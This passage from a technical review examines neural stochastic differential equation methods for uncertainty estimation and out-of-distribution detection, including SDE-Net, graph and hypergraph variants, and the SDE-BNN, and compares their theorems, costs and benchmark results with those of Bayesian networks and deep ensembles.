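- One penalizes η where it fails to curve upwards, like the bottom of a bowl, within about a radius r of a training point.
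- One rewards strong curvature, so that η approaches 1 soon after leaving the data.

The data loss stays in place as well, to keep the predictions close to the observed paths.

These are penalties, not hard constraints, and they cannot all reach zero on dense data. A function that curves strictly upwards throughout a ball has at most one flat point there. Two training points less than r apart therefore cannot both be flat points of η, so the trained η is a compromise between the penalties. The penalties also act only near the data, so they do not guarantee that η stays close to 1 far away. It does in the plots by Djeumou and colleagues, but these cover only two small two-dimensional datasets.

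### Guarantees for graph models

Later work by Bergna, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2024), *Uncertainty Modeling in Graph Neural Networks via Stochastic Differential Equations*, offers more theorems for LGNSDE, a model for graph data such as papers linked by citations. The representations of all nodes follow one stochastic differential equation, with a graph neural network as the drift and a fixed diffusion. Bergna and colleagues assume that the drift and diffusion are Lipschitz, that neither grows faster than linearly with the state, and that the starting state has a finite mean square.

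The LGNSDE paper relies on a theorem from earlier work on graphs to show that its equation has a unique solution. As quoted, that theorem describes an equation with a linear drift, while LGNSDE's drift is a neural network. This mismatch matters little, because the paper's three assumptions are the usual ones for the standard existence theorem. Kong and colleagues' result is a special case of that standard theorem.

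Their first proposition bounds the variance of the output ŷ by the variance of the hidden, or latent, state H:

Var(ŷ) ≤ L² Var(H)

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the readout, the layer that turns the final state into an output. The published proof contains a mistake. It equates the latent variance with the accumulated noise and leaves out the drift, so for the linear example with a = 1, g = 1 and T = 1 it would give 1 instead of 3.19. The final inequality is nevertheless correct. A variance is half the average squared gap between two independent draws, and the readout can stretch any gap by at most a factor of L.

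That argument holds for any random state, whether or not it comes from a differential equation. The inequality also ensures only that the outputs are close together when the latent states are, whereas OOD detection requires the outputs to spread out when the latent states do. For example, a readout that gives the same output for every latent state would satisfy the inequality, but its outputs would never spread out.

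Bergna and colleagues interpret the variance from the Brownian motion as aleatoric uncertainty and attribute epistemic uncertainty to the Bayesian treatment of the latent state. Kong and colleagues interpret the same kind of term as epistemic. The theorems hold under either interpretation, so we cannot use them to determine which kind of uncertainty the noise represents.

The second proposition concerns robustness. If two starting states differ by ε and receive the same noise, then

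average gap at time t ≤ ε · exp((L_f + L_g²/2) t)

where L_f and L_g are the Lipschitz constants of drift and diffusion. LGNSDE's diffusion is constant in practice, so L_g is zero. At t = 1 the gap is at most 2.7ε for L_f = 1, and at most 148ε for L_f = 5.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hypergraph Neural Stochastic Diffusion*, a manuscript submitted for publication, state the most detailed results. Their model, HyperNSD, works on hypergraphs, in which one link can join more than two nodes, as when several people write a paper together. Drift and noise both pass through a matrix that records which node belongs to which link. Zhou and colleagues derive the regularity of drift and diffusion from the architecture instead of assuming it, and obtain these guarantees:

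| Result | Conditions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Well-posedness | Starting state has a finite mean square | One solution on every finite interval, whose mean squared size grows at most linearly with time |
| Stability to the starting state | Same noise, both solutions still within a size R | Mean squared gap at most a constant times the initial one |
| Stability to the hypergraph | Same starting state, both solutions still within R, learned weights vary smoothly with the structure | Mean squared gap at most a constant times the squared change in the structure matrix |
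| Limits on the noise | Connected hypergraph | In each feature, one weighted sum over all nodes never changes |
| Numerical convergence | Exact and simulated solutions still within R | Mean squared error of Euler-Maruyama at most a constant times the step size |

The first guarantee is stronger than what a general Lipschitz condition gives, because HyperNSD's drift can only reduce the overall size of the state, as a negative a does in the linear example. The state therefore cannot grow exponentially the way it does when a = 1. The last guarantee implies that halving the bound on the typical error takes four times as many steps. The stability and convergence constants depend on R and the length of the interval, and may be large.

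Zhou and colleagues suggest that the stability results explain HyperNSD's robustness when the data shift. But detecting a shift requires the model's output to change in response, and a stability theorem only limits how large that change can be. None of these results compares the noise on training nodes with the noise on OOD nodes.

HyperNSD's design also protects it from collapse in a way the theorems do not mention. Each node's noise weights over its links are positive and sum to one, so they cannot all shrink to zero. Training therefore cannot switch off the noise for a familiar node. It can only move the noise from one link to another, and if a node has a single link, that link's weight is always 1.

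### Confidence far from the data

A network built from linear layers and ReLUs can assign nearly 100% probability to one class for inputs arbitrarily far from its training data. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and in each region every raw output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying any input by a growing factor s moves it along a straight line, where it crosses finitely many borders and then stays in one region. From there on, each raw output rises or falls at a constant rate. If one class has a higher rate than all others, its lead grows without limit and its softmax probability approaches 100%. With two classes and a lead of 0.5s, the probability is 88% at s = 4 and 99.995% at s = 20.

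Pixel values have an upper limit, so an image can only move a limited distance from the training data. The result matters more for tables of measurements, which often have no such limit. It also raises a doubt about SDE-Net, because its remedy for overconfidence is itself a neural network.

Applying the result to the diffusion net is an inference from its architecture, not a published theorem. If the layers before the final sigmoid are linear or ReLU layers, the number r that enters the sigmoid also eventually changes at a constant rate along the line. If r rises, g approaches its maximum, as it should. If r falls, g approaches zero, and the diffusion net assigns less uncertainty to extremely distant inputs than to the training data.

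Suppose the inputs are single numbers, the training data lie near 0 and the pseudo-outliers all lie near 6. The function r(x) = 2x − 6 separates them well, with the sigmoid giving 0.002 at 0 and 0.998 at 6. But it gives 0.00000002 at −6, which is as far from the training data as 6 is. Pseudo-outliers on both sides would correct this, and a ReLU network could then learn r(x) = 2|x| − 6.

In few dimensions, Gaussian noise scatters pseudo-outliers on all sides of the training data. This is consistent with the success of Kong and colleagues' toy test, where the diffusion net had one hidden ReLU layer. With hundreds of dimensions, random noise leaves most directions unsampled, and the training loss does not determine the sign of the diffusion net's slope in directions without pseudo-outliers.

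A second inference is that, for inputs without natural limits, the hidden-state variance is a safer score than the averaged class probabilities, even if g behaves perfectly. The noise cap limits g, while the lead of the winning class can grow without limit. In the earlier example, an average lead of 4 and noise with a standard deviation of 10 gave an averaged probability of about 0.65. If g is already at its maximum there and the input moves outwards until the average lead is 50, nearly every run chooses the same class with near-certainty, and the confidence score is high enough for the input to be accepted. Var(x_T) would still reveal it, because the lower bound on the variance depends on g and not on how far away the input is.

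### No detector suits all outliers

No architecture can make OOD detection learnable without assumptions about the outliers. To see why, suppose each input is a single number, familiar inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the detector's designer knows this distribution exactly, as if from unlimited training data.

If the familiar data are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the best detector depends on the outliers. If the outliers are normal with mean 1 and the same variance, the best detector treats smaller numbers as more familiar and has an AUROC of 76%. If their mean is −1, that detector's AUROC is 24%, worse than guessing, and the best detector reverses the ranking. Ranking by distance from 0 gives 64% in both cases. No single ranking reaches 76% in both, and additional familiar data would not help, since the designer already knows their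 distribution.

With limited data, a detector can still fail even if familiar inputs and outliers never overlap. A training set without crossed sevens may come from a population that rarely writes them, or from one that never does and where the same shape is a foreign symbol. A detector trained on that set classifies the shape the same way in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

Every method therefore relies on an assumption about outliers. SDE-Net assumes that whatever distinguishes clean training inputs from noisy copies also distinguishes clean inputs from real outliers. Djeumou and colleagues assume that an input's Euclidean distance from the training data measures how unfamiliar it is. That assumption is plausible for the speed and rotation of a drone but doubtful for raw images, where moving a handwritten 3 a few pixels to the side can change the pixel values more than turning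 it into an 8.

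## How this differs from Bayesian networks and ensembles

SDE-Net's assumption about outliers comes from the artificial outliers in its training data. Bayesian networks and deep ensembles normally train without outliers, so their assumptions must come from elsewhere. All of these methods compare several random predictions for the same input, but the source of the randomness differs, so the same amount of disagreement between predictions can mean different things.

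| Method | Source of randomness | What the user specifies beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | Weights drawn from a posterior | A prior over the weights and a way to approximate the posterior |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Units switched off at random in each pass | The dropout rate |
| Deep ensemble | Random starting weights of separately trained networks | The architecture and the number of networks |
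| SDE-Net | Brownian noise in the hidden state | The artificial outliers and the noise cap |

### What disagreement means in each method

A model with a single weight shows how Bayesian uncertainty behaves. Suppose y = wx plus noise of variance 1, and the prior for w is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. After n observations at x = 1, the posterior variance of w is 1/(1 + n), and the uncertainty about w gives the prediction at any x a variance of

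x² / (1 + n)

With nine observations, this is 0.1 at x = 1 and 10 at x = 10. With 99 observations, it falls to 0.01 and 1. Weights drawn from the posterior therefore disagree less as data accumulate and more as x moves away from the data, and this requires no artificial outliers.

Kong and colleagues object to Bayesian networks because it is much harder to foresee what a prior over the weights implies for the predictions when the network is deep. Their own baselines illustrate the problem. They set the prior variance to 0.1 for Bayes by Backprop, which learns a mean and a variance for each weight, and to 0.01 for p-SGLD, which adds noise to the training steps so that the weights keep moving through the posterior. They chose both values to make training converge, not because they believed the weights were that small. They also point out that methods like Bayes by Backprop may underestimate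 uncertainty, while sampling methods are slow and require many copies of the weights.

Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random subset of units in every pass, during both training and testing, and can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference. But the spread of its predictions need not shrink with more data. For example, if the true relation in the one-weight model is y = 2x, and dropout removes the weight half the time and doubles it otherwise, the average squared error is lowest at w = 1. At x = 1, the trained model then predicts 0 or 2 with equal probability, whether it saw ten training examples or ten million. A large network averages over many units, which reduces the spread, but the scale of the noise still depends on the dropout rate the user chose.

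Deep ensembles have the opposite weakness in this small model. All members converge to the same least-squares weight, so after two observations their predictions are identical, although the Bayesian variance of w is still 1/3. In large networks, many weight settings fit the training data about equally well, and different random starts lead to different ones. The spread of the members' predictions then reflects how much the solutions that training finds can vary while still fitting the data, and it usually shrinks as more data rule some of them out. However, no term in the training loss makes the predictions differ on an outlier.

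In SDE-Net, the diffusion net g sets the amount of disagreement according to its estimate of how strongly an input resembles the artificial outliers. The loss for g averages over the training inputs, so the ideal g is the same for ten thousand digits as for ten million from the same distribution. More data can make g a more accurate detector, but the ideal amount of noise does not fall as 1/n, where n is the number of training inputs. Training g does not use the digit labels either, so adding a million unlabelled digits of an unusual style to its training batches would lower the noise on that style, even though the classifier had learned nothing about which digits they were.

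### Is SDE-Net's variance epistemic?

The usual Bayesian definition of epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between the prediction y and the weights θ, given the input x and the training data D:

I(y; θ | x, D) = H[average of p(y | x, θ)] − average of H[p(y | x, θ)]

Both averages are over weights drawn from the posterior. This quantity is the disagreement term of the earlier entropy formula, and it is also the information that the true label of x is expected to give about the weights. In the earlier example, two predictions split 90/10 and 10/90 between "4" and "9". If each comes from an equally plausible setting of the weights, seeing the label cuts the uncertainty about which setting is right from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. The label therefore provides 0.53 bits, which equals the disagreement between the two predictions.

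A trained SDE-Net has a single value for each weight, so under this definition its epistemic uncertainty is zero for every input. One can still apply the formula to its ten runs, but it then measures the information that a label gives about the Brownian path. Each run draws a new path, so knowing an old one does not help with later predictions.

Adding g(x₀)√Δt Z to the state in SDE-Net has the same effect as giving a layer a random bias. The spread of this bias depends on the image, whereas a Bayesian posterior over biases is a single distribution for all inputs. SDE-Net also draws its noise separately for each image. A Bayesian network with one draw of weights will usually give nearly the same answer to two nearly identical photographs, so its answers to them vary together across draws. This correlation indicates that a label for one photograph would largely settle the other, which would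 help an active learner choose a batch of images to label. SDE-Net's noise does not provide this correlation because it is independent between images.

Xu and colleagues call SDE-Net's training objective heuristic. In *Neural SDE-based Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, Tharzeen, Dahale and Natarajan write that the method does not assess uncertainty in a rigorous and principled way.

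Kong and colleagues call the variance epistemic under a looser definition of epistemic uncertainty, as ignorance about the model that comes from a lack of data and is high in regions without training data. By that standard, the noise only has to be larger in those regions, and they train g to make it so. They accept that Bayesian inference produces this pattern implicitly, but reply that it can take a lot of computation, while a diffusion net can set the level of uncertainty for each input directly. They regard the outlier term as a belief about the model, stated through data instead of a prior on the weights.

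This reply is a good defence of SDE-Net as a detector, because OOD detection needs only a score that ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. But it does not show that Var(x_T) measures how much the model would learn from further labels. "Learned unfamiliarity" would be a more accurate name for what Var(x_T) captures. A Bayesian definition does not guarantee a good estimate either, because the estimate depends on the prior and on how well the approximation follows the posterior. In the sine-curve example of Hafner and colleagues, for instance, a standard Bayesian network was overconfident outside its training data.

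### A Bayesian network with infinitely many layers

Xu and colleagues' model, the SDE-BNN, puts fixed noise on the weights, which form a continuous path w(t) from depth 0 to depth 1. The hidden state follows an ordinary differential equation that uses the weights at the current depth, and it receives no noise of its own.

1. **Choose a prior over weight paths.** The prior is an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, dw = −w dt + σ dW, in which noise disturbs each weight while the drift pulls it back towards zero. Starting from a fixed value, a weight has variance σ²(1 − exp(−2t))/2 at depth t, which never exceeds σ²/2. The more obvious choice, an independent Gaussian for each weight in each layer, becomes white noise in the limit of infinitely many layers, and its variance is hard to keep finite.
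2. **Add a learned drift.** The approximate posterior has the same σ, but its drift is −w + NN(w, t), where NN is a small neural network. Its output is zero at the start of training, so the posterior begins as an exact copy of the prior. (The published formula has the opposite sign in front of the prior drift, which contradicts the paper's own description and looks like a slip.)
3. **Penalize departures from the prior.** The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions over whole paths:

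   KL = E[ ∫₀¹ ½ ‖u‖² dt ], with u = (prior drift − posterior drift) / σ

4. **Train.** The model maximizes the expected log-likelihood of the data minus this penalty. For image classification, Xu and colleagues sample one weight path at a time.
5. **Predict.** The model draws several weight paths, solves for the hidden state under each, and averages the predictions.

The penalty formula can be derived from one short step. Over a time Δt, the prior and posterior each change a weight by a Gaussian amount with variance σ²Δt, and their means differ by NN × Δt. The divergence between two Gaussians of equal variance is the squared difference between their means divided by twice the variance, which here is NN² Δt/(2σ²). Adding up all the steps gives the integral. With σ = 0.1 and a total time of 1, a constant correction of 0.1 to one weight gives a penalty of 0.5, and a correction of 0.2 gives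 a penalty of 2.

The same calculation shows why the posterior must have the same σ as the prior. If the posterior had σ = 0.1 and the prior σ = 0.2, every step would add about 0.32 to the divergence, however short the step. The total would be about 6.4 after twenty steps, about 640 after two thousand, and infinite in the continuous limit.

A fixed σ prevents diffusion collapse, but uncertainty in the weights can still shrink as data accumulate, because the learned drift can pull them more strongly towards a good value. If the total drift is −k(w − m), a weight settles around m with variance σ²/(2k). For σ = 0.1, its standard deviation is 0.07 when k = 1 and 0.01 when k = 50. With a larger dataset, the likelihood counts for more relative to the penalty, so training can favour a stronger pull even if it increases the penalty.

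In theory, a large enough drift network can approximate the true posterior as closely as desired. Xu and colleagues tested much more limited networks. To save parameters, they used hidden layers of 2, 128 and 2 units in the drift network for CIFAR-10. If the last layer is linear, the correction at any given depth can respond to the current weights in only two directions. In all other directions it can shift the weights but cannot damp their noise, so most of the spread remains that of the prior no matter how much data the model has. This is an inference from the architecture, but it means the theoretical guarantee is weak evidence of how closely the tested models approximate the true posterior.

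### Accuracy and calibration of the SDE-BNN

Xu and colleagues compared the SDE-BNN with ordinary and Bayesian networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Mean-field models give each weight its own independent Gaussian. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a computationally intensive sampling method that Xu and colleagues call the gold standard for approximating a posterior.

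| Model | MNIST accuracy | MNIST ECE | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32 | 99.46% | 2.88% | 87.35% | 8.47% |
| Neural ODE | 98.90% | 1.11% | 88.30% | 8.71% |
| Mean-field ResNet32 | 99.44% | 2.76% | 86.97% | 3.04% |
| Mean-field neural ODE | 98.81% | 2.63% | 81.59% | 3.62% |
| Deep ensemble (quoted) | – | – | 89.22% | 2.79% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (quoted) | 98.31% | 1.79% | 90.70% | 5.94% |
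| SDE-BNN | 99.30% | 0.63% | 89.84% | 7.19% |

The quoted figures come from earlier work with a modified ResNet and a single random seed, so they are not a like-for-like comparison.

On MNIST, the SDE-BNN has the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in the table. On CIFAR-10, it is about eight points more accurate than the mean-field neural ODE, but its ECE of 7.19% is more than twice that of the mean-field ResNet32 (3.04%) and the quoted deep ensemble (2.79%). Xu and colleagues describe the SDE-BNN as better calibrated than the mean-field ResNet. That is true on MNIST but not on clean CIFAR-10 images, where it is better calibrated only than networks without any Bayesian treatment.

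Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also had a higher ECE on CIFAR-10 than the ensemble, so a closer approximation to the posterior does not necessarily give better-calibrated probabilities.

Xu and colleagues tried two refinements. The first treats the starting weights as random too, whereas the standard model learns a single value for each. After 300 epochs (passes through the training data), this reduced the CIFAR-10 ECE from 7.53% to 6.56% at the same accuracy of about 88%. The second estimates gradients with less noise. It raised training accuracy from 95.9% to 96.9%, but test accuracy fell from 89.84% to 89.10% and the ECE rose slightly.

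The results under distribution shift are more favourable. Xu and colleagues tested the trained models on CIFAR10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and simulated weather, at five levels of severity. The SDE-BNN had lower error and better calibration than both the ordinary and the mean-field ResNet32, although it had not trained on the corruptions. They report that its absolute corruption error was about 4.4% below that of the two ResNets, but do not make clear whether they first subtracted the error on clean images. If they did not, more than half of the advantage was already present on clean images, where the SDE-BNN's accuracy was 2.5 points above one ResNet's and 2.9 above the other's.

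The corrupted images still belong to the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so the test measures whether predictions remain accurate and well calibrated under covariate shift, not whether the model can flag objects from unknown classes.

### Making only part of the network random

The SDE-BNN is slow because every step of the solver must update all the weights as well as the hidden state. *Partially Stochastic Infinitely Deep Bayesian Neural Networks* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Meunier and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to reduce this computation by removing the noise from part of the model.

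A vertical cut adds noise only over part of the network's depth, such as the first or last 10%. If the noisy part comes first, its random final weights carry over into the rest of the network, unless the model restarts the weights from learned values. A horizontal cut keeps some weights random at every depth and makes the others deterministic. The two groups need separate drift networks, because a drift that depended on the random weights would make the deterministic ones random as well.

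They compared these versions with their own rerun of the SDE-BNN on CIFAR-10:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC for outliers | Seconds per training epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDE-BNN, rerun | 86.04% | 9.13% | 84% | 372 |
| Noise in the last 10% of depth | 87.84% | 4.73% | 88% | 289 |
| Noise in the first 10% of depth | 85.34% | 3.56% | 88% | 295 |
| Noise in half of the weights | 87.78% | 4.29% | 86% | 317 |

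With noise only in the last 10% of the network's depth, each epoch took 22% less time than with the full SDE-BNN, and 10,000 test predictions took 32 seconds instead of 44. Total training time fell from about 31 hours to 8, mostly because training needed 100 epochs instead of 300.

The rerun was less accurate and worse calibrated than the original SDE-BNN, which had 89.84% accuracy and an ECE of 7.19%. The partly random models are better calibrated than the original but less accurate. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues also include a ResNet32 with a Laplace approximation on its last layer, which fits a Gaussian around that layer's trained weights. It had 92.10% accuracy and an ECE of 2.98%, both better than any of the four models in the table.

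Low calibration error can also be a sign of unfinished training. When they trained the SDE-BNN for only as long as their own models needed, its ECE was only 1.52%, but its accuracy was 70%. With more training, accuracy rose and calibration worsened, which they attribute to overfitting.

In the experiments, the share of depth with noise did not correlate with the quality of predictions or uncertainty estimates, so limiting the noise to save computation need not make either worse. The average entropy of predictions on outliers was 0.56 for the fully random SDE-BNN and 0.95 for the model with noise in only the first 10% of its depth. If the spread of predictions between runs measured all the uncertainty in the weights, we would expect it to shrink when most of the network is made deterministic. The higher entropy does not by itself show that the spread grew, because entropy also includes aleatoric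 uncertainty.

On corrupted images, the SDE-BNN's entropy rose by 0.12 from the second to the fifth level of severity, the smallest increase of the four models. This result does not support a caption in the paper that describes the increase as especially strong.

The paper also contains two theorems about what such networks can represent. The first concerns a limitation that Xu and colleagues had noticed in one dimension. For a fixed path of weights, the hidden states of two inputs follow the same differential equation and cannot cross, so if the state is a single number, the inputs keep their order. Such a network cannot map numbers near zero to −1 and numbers on either side of them to +1. The same problem arises for a disc and a ring around it if the hidden state has no more dimensions than the input. The second theorem shows that with enough extra dimensions, a partly random network can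 approximate any conditional distribution of y given x that meets mild conditions. Xu and colleagues had already added extra dimensions to their fully random model, so the difference between the theorems comes from the added dimensions and does not show that partial noise is more expressive. The second theorem also does not show that training will find the right distribution.

### Replacing repeated runs with a mean and a covariance

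Instead of simulating many paths, one can compute how their mean and spread change with depth. Jahanshahi and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation Networks for Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, do this with two coupled equations:

dμ/dt = f(μ, t)

dΣ/dt = JΣ + ΣJᵀ + Q

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the state, and J is the Jacobian of f, which describes how f responds to small changes in the state. A second network produces Q, the rate at which noise enters, which corresponds to g² in SDE-Net. A single pass through an ordinary solver gives both the prediction and its uncertainty.

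For a linear drift, these equations are exact and reproduce the earlier formula g²(exp(2aT) − 1)/(2a). For a curved drift they are an approximation, because f evaluated at the mean state differs from the mean of f. The approximation is accurate only when the spread is small, which is a drawback for OOD detection because outliers are supposed to have a large spread.

The earlier two-class example shows how large the error can be. With an average logit of 4 and a standard deviation of 10, repeated runs give class A an average probability of 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.44. A linear approximation of the softmax around the mean logit gives 0.98 and 0.18, so an outlier would get the same confidence score as a familiar input. Sampling logits from the final Gaussian avoids this error and takes little compute, but errors from earlier layers would remain.

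The covariance matrix can also require a lot of computation. A state of 1,000 numbers has 500,500 separate variances and covariances. Jahanshahi and Zhu's tests on simple physical systems use states of two numbers and track only the variances.

On three such systems, including a damped oscillator, close to 95% of observations fell inside the network's 95% intervals, compared with 5%, 16% and 14% for an ensemble of five neural ODEs. On the chaotic Lorenz system, the network's coverage was again about 95%, while an ensemble of eight reached at most 57%. The ensembles were at a disadvantage because their members predict only the mean, so their intervals reflect disagreement between members but not measurement noise. On the Lorenz system, the network also had a higher prediction error than the ensemble at every forecasting distance.

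In a further test on artificial time series, the 95% intervals contained 98.5% of the true values, but the 50% intervals contained only 31.8%. The 50% intervals were therefore too narrow, which is a sign of overconfidence, although Jahanshahi and Zhu interpret the result as caution. These tests measure forecast quality. The noise network trains without outliers and without a distribution over weights, so nothing in its design makes Q rise on an unfamiliar input.

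Tharzeen and colleagues apply the same idea to dropout. In a residual layer, dropout multiplies the correction f by a random factor that is 1/p with probability p and 0 otherwise. This factor has mean 1 and variance (1 − p)/p. Replacing it with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance gives a stochastic differential equation with drift f and diffusion

g = √((1 − p)/p) × f

The noise is proportional to the size of the layer's correction. It is a third as large as the correction at p = 0.9 and three times as large at p = 0.1. The UQ-Net model computes a mean and a covariance for each layer of an already trained network.

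UQ-Net took 8.8 seconds on a California house-price dataset, compared with 79 seconds for Monte Carlo dropout. The calibration score compares the predicted spread with the actual errors, and lower is better. On the house prices, UQ-Net scored better at all nine dropout settings, with scores from 0.43 to 0.67 against 0.76 to 6.14 for dropout. On artificial regression data, it scored better at only four of the nine.

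UQ-Net and dropout must be producing quite different estimates, since they scored 0.43 and 6.14 on the house prices at p = 0.1. If UQ-Net were only a faster way of computing dropout's spread, the scores should have been similar. A linear approximation would already lose accuracy with noise three times as large as the correction. The published covariance equation also has a problem, because its noise term contains the slope of g instead of g itself. Taken literally, the equation implies that noise of constant strength adds no variance.

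### What each method costs

Kong and colleagues used the following settings on MNIST, where the baselines are ResNets with six residual blocks:

| Method | Training | Stored parameters | Passes per test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 1 run of 40 epochs | 0.58 million | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 run of 40 epochs | 0.58 million | 50 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 1 run of 200 epochs | 1.02 million | 50 |
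| p-SGLD | 1 run of 200 epochs | 29 million for 50 copies | 50 |
| Deep ensemble | 5 runs of 40 epochs | 2.9 million | 5 |
| SDE-Net | 1 run of 40 epochs | 0.28 million | 10 |

SDE-Net takes less computation to train than the ensemble. Each epoch takes somewhat more than an ordinary one because the diffusion net must also process a batch of artificial outliers, but the extra computation is far less than training four additional networks would require.

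SDE-Net also stores about a tenth as many parameters as the ensemble in the table. Most of this reduction comes from using the same drift weights at all six steps, not from the noise. An ensemble of five networks that shared weights across depth in the same way would need about 1.4 million parameters, half as many as the ensemble in the table but five times as many as SDE-Net.

Kong and colleagues varied the number of passes at test time, with MNIST as the familiar data and house numbers as outliers. The Bayesian methods (dropout, Bayes by Backprop and p-SGLD) all needed more passes than SDE-Net to reach their best detection. The ensemble gained little from having more than five members.

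The ensemble may still be faster than SDE-Net at prediction time. SDE-Net needs to compute its input layers and diffusion net only once per image, because they give the same result in every run, but ten runs of six steps require 60 evaluations of the drift net. Five ResNets with six blocks each require 30 block evaluations, plus five passes through the input layers. A drift evaluation takes about as much computation as a residual block, so SDE-Net does roughly twice as much computation in the main part of the network. If a model is trained once and then classifies millions of images, this extra computation can outweigh what SDE-Net saves by training one network instead of five.

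## Controlled tests on images and tabular data

Kong and colleagues tested how well SDE-Net and six other methods detected outliers among images and, in a smaller test, in tabular data about songs. For images, they trained each classifier on one dataset, mixed that dataset's test images with images from another dataset, and ranked all the images by the probability the classifier assigned to its predicted class. The networks were all small, with at most about a million parameters each.

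### Detection on four pairs of image datasets

Two of the tests used MNIST as the familiar dataset, and the other two used SVHN, the photographed house numbers. The baselines were an ordinary ResNet with the confidence score, a deep ensemble of five ResNets, Monte Carlo dropout, Bayes by Backprop, p-SGLD and a prior network. A prior network predicts a distribution over sets of class probabilities instead of a single set, and it was the only baseline that also trained on artificial outliers. The table gives the AUROC for each pair of datasets, averaged over five random initializations. Kong and colleagues give a single figure for the ensemble.

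| Method | MNIST, SEMEION | MNIST, SVHN | SVHN, CIFAR-10 | SVHN, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 98.3% | 96.8% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 98.8% | 98.0% | 94.6% | 93.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 97.6% | 95.9% | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| Prior network | 96.1% | 94.1% | 89.9% | 89.1% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 94.8% | 96.0% | 90.4% | 90.6% |
| p-SGLD | 89.1% | 95.7% | 94.3% | 91.3% |
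| SDE-Net | 99.9% | 99.5% | 97.8% | 97.0% |

SDE-Net had the highest AUROC on every pair. Its lead over the ensemble was at least seven times the standard deviation of its own AUROC across initializations, so favorable starting weights do not explain the lead.

The difference looks larger at a fixed threshold. With SVHN as the familiar dataset and a threshold that accepts 95% of its house numbers, the ensemble rejected 66.5% of CIFAR-10 photographs and SDE-Net rejected 87.5%. But the ensemble was hardly better than a single ResNet, which rejected 66.1%, so beating the ensemble in this test means little more than beating an ordinary network.

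The two MNIST tests are weak evidence that a model can recognise unknown kinds of object, because the SEMEION handwritten digits and the house numbers have the same ten labels as MNIST. SDE-Net rejected 99.6% of the SEMEION digits, although a good digit classifier may well have read most of them correctly. Kong and colleagues do not report how many SDE-Net read correctly. They also enlarged the SEMEION images to MNIST's 28 by 28 pixels, so a detector could respond to traces of the enlargement instead of the handwriting.

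The SVHN tests are more convincing because the outliers show animals and objects, and all the images are small colour photographs. However, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are similar, so the result on one adds little to the result on the other. None of the four pairs tests a new class that resembles the familiar ones, such as a letter among digits.

SDE-Net was less accurate than the ordinary ResNet on SVHN, classifying 94.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the ResNet and 95.4% for the ensemble. SVHN has 26,032 test images, so SDE-Net made about 260 more mistakes than the ResNet, an increase of about a fifth. On MNIST the difference was only 0.1 percentage points.

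The cause of this loss is unclear. SDE-Net has fewer parameters because it uses the same drift weights at all six steps, and the noise may also disturb its predictions for some familiar house numbers. Kong and colleagues suggest that stacking several SDE-Net blocks would improve accuracy, but they give no results. Other methods that train on outliers can also lose accuracy. For example, outlier exposure trains a classifier to give every class the same probability on outliers. In *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), it lost 1.58% of accuracy on CIFAR images relative to an ordinary network.

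### The advantage depends on training with outliers

Kong and colleagues also trained SDE-Net without the part of its loss that uses outliers. Its advantage over the ordinary ResNet disappeared on all four pairs. The AUROC on SVHN and CIFAR-10 fell from 97.8% to 93.9%, slightly below the ResNet's 94.4%. The share of outliers that each model rejected, at a threshold accepting 95% of familiar images, follows the same pattern:

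| Familiar, unfamiliar data | Ordinary ResNet | SDE-Net without outlier training | SDE-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SEMEION | 94.0% | 93.7% | 99.6% |
| MNIST, SVHN | 90.1% | 90.3% | 97.8% |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 66.1% | 68.2% | 87.5% |
| SVHN, CIFAR-100 | 64.6% | 65.2% | 83.4% |

Writing a network as a stochastic differential equation therefore does not by itself make it better at detecting outliers. Kong and colleagues rightly present the ablation as evidence that the outlier term is necessary. It is also evidence that the other differences between SDE-Net and a ResNet, such as the shared weights, contribute little or nothing to detection.

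It is harder to tell whether the noise contributes anything, because Kong and colleagues do not specify what still trained the diffusion net g in this experiment. If they removed only the term for outliers, the remaining term still pushes g toward small values on training images, and nothing prevents g from being small on all other images too. The model would then be close to a neural ODE, which gives the same output on every run. The ablation would have removed most of the noise along with the outliers, so it could not show what the noise adds once g has learned to detect outliers.

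A model without a stochastic differential equation can detect unfamiliar data nearly as well as SDE-Net when both are trained with outliers. In *Be Bayesian by Attachments to Catch More Uncertainty*, Shen, Pan and colleagues (2023) attached small Bayesian modules to an ordinary ResNet and used outliers in training to increase the variance of some of the modules' weights. With MNIST as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, their model's AUROC rose from 97.6% without outliers to 99.4% with them, while SDE-Net's rose from 96.6% to 99.5%. This suggests that the noise need not be Brownian motion in the hidden state, though it does not show that noise is unnecessary, because their model still uses random weights.

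These results make the main comparison look uneven, since five of the six baselines were trained without outliers. The prior network was trained with them, yet it had a lower AUROC than the ordinary ResNet on every pair. Training on outliers therefore does not guarantee better detection, and SDE-Net uses them well. But the prior network is only one of many methods that train on outliers. A closer comparison would apply outlier exposure to an ordinary ResNet, with the same noisy images as outliers, but Kong and colleagues did not include one.

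They also do not explain how they chose the noise caps. If they did so by comparing several values on the test outliers, the results would favour SDE-Net, because in practice those outliers would not be available when setting the caps.

### Would the diffusion net detect outliers alone?

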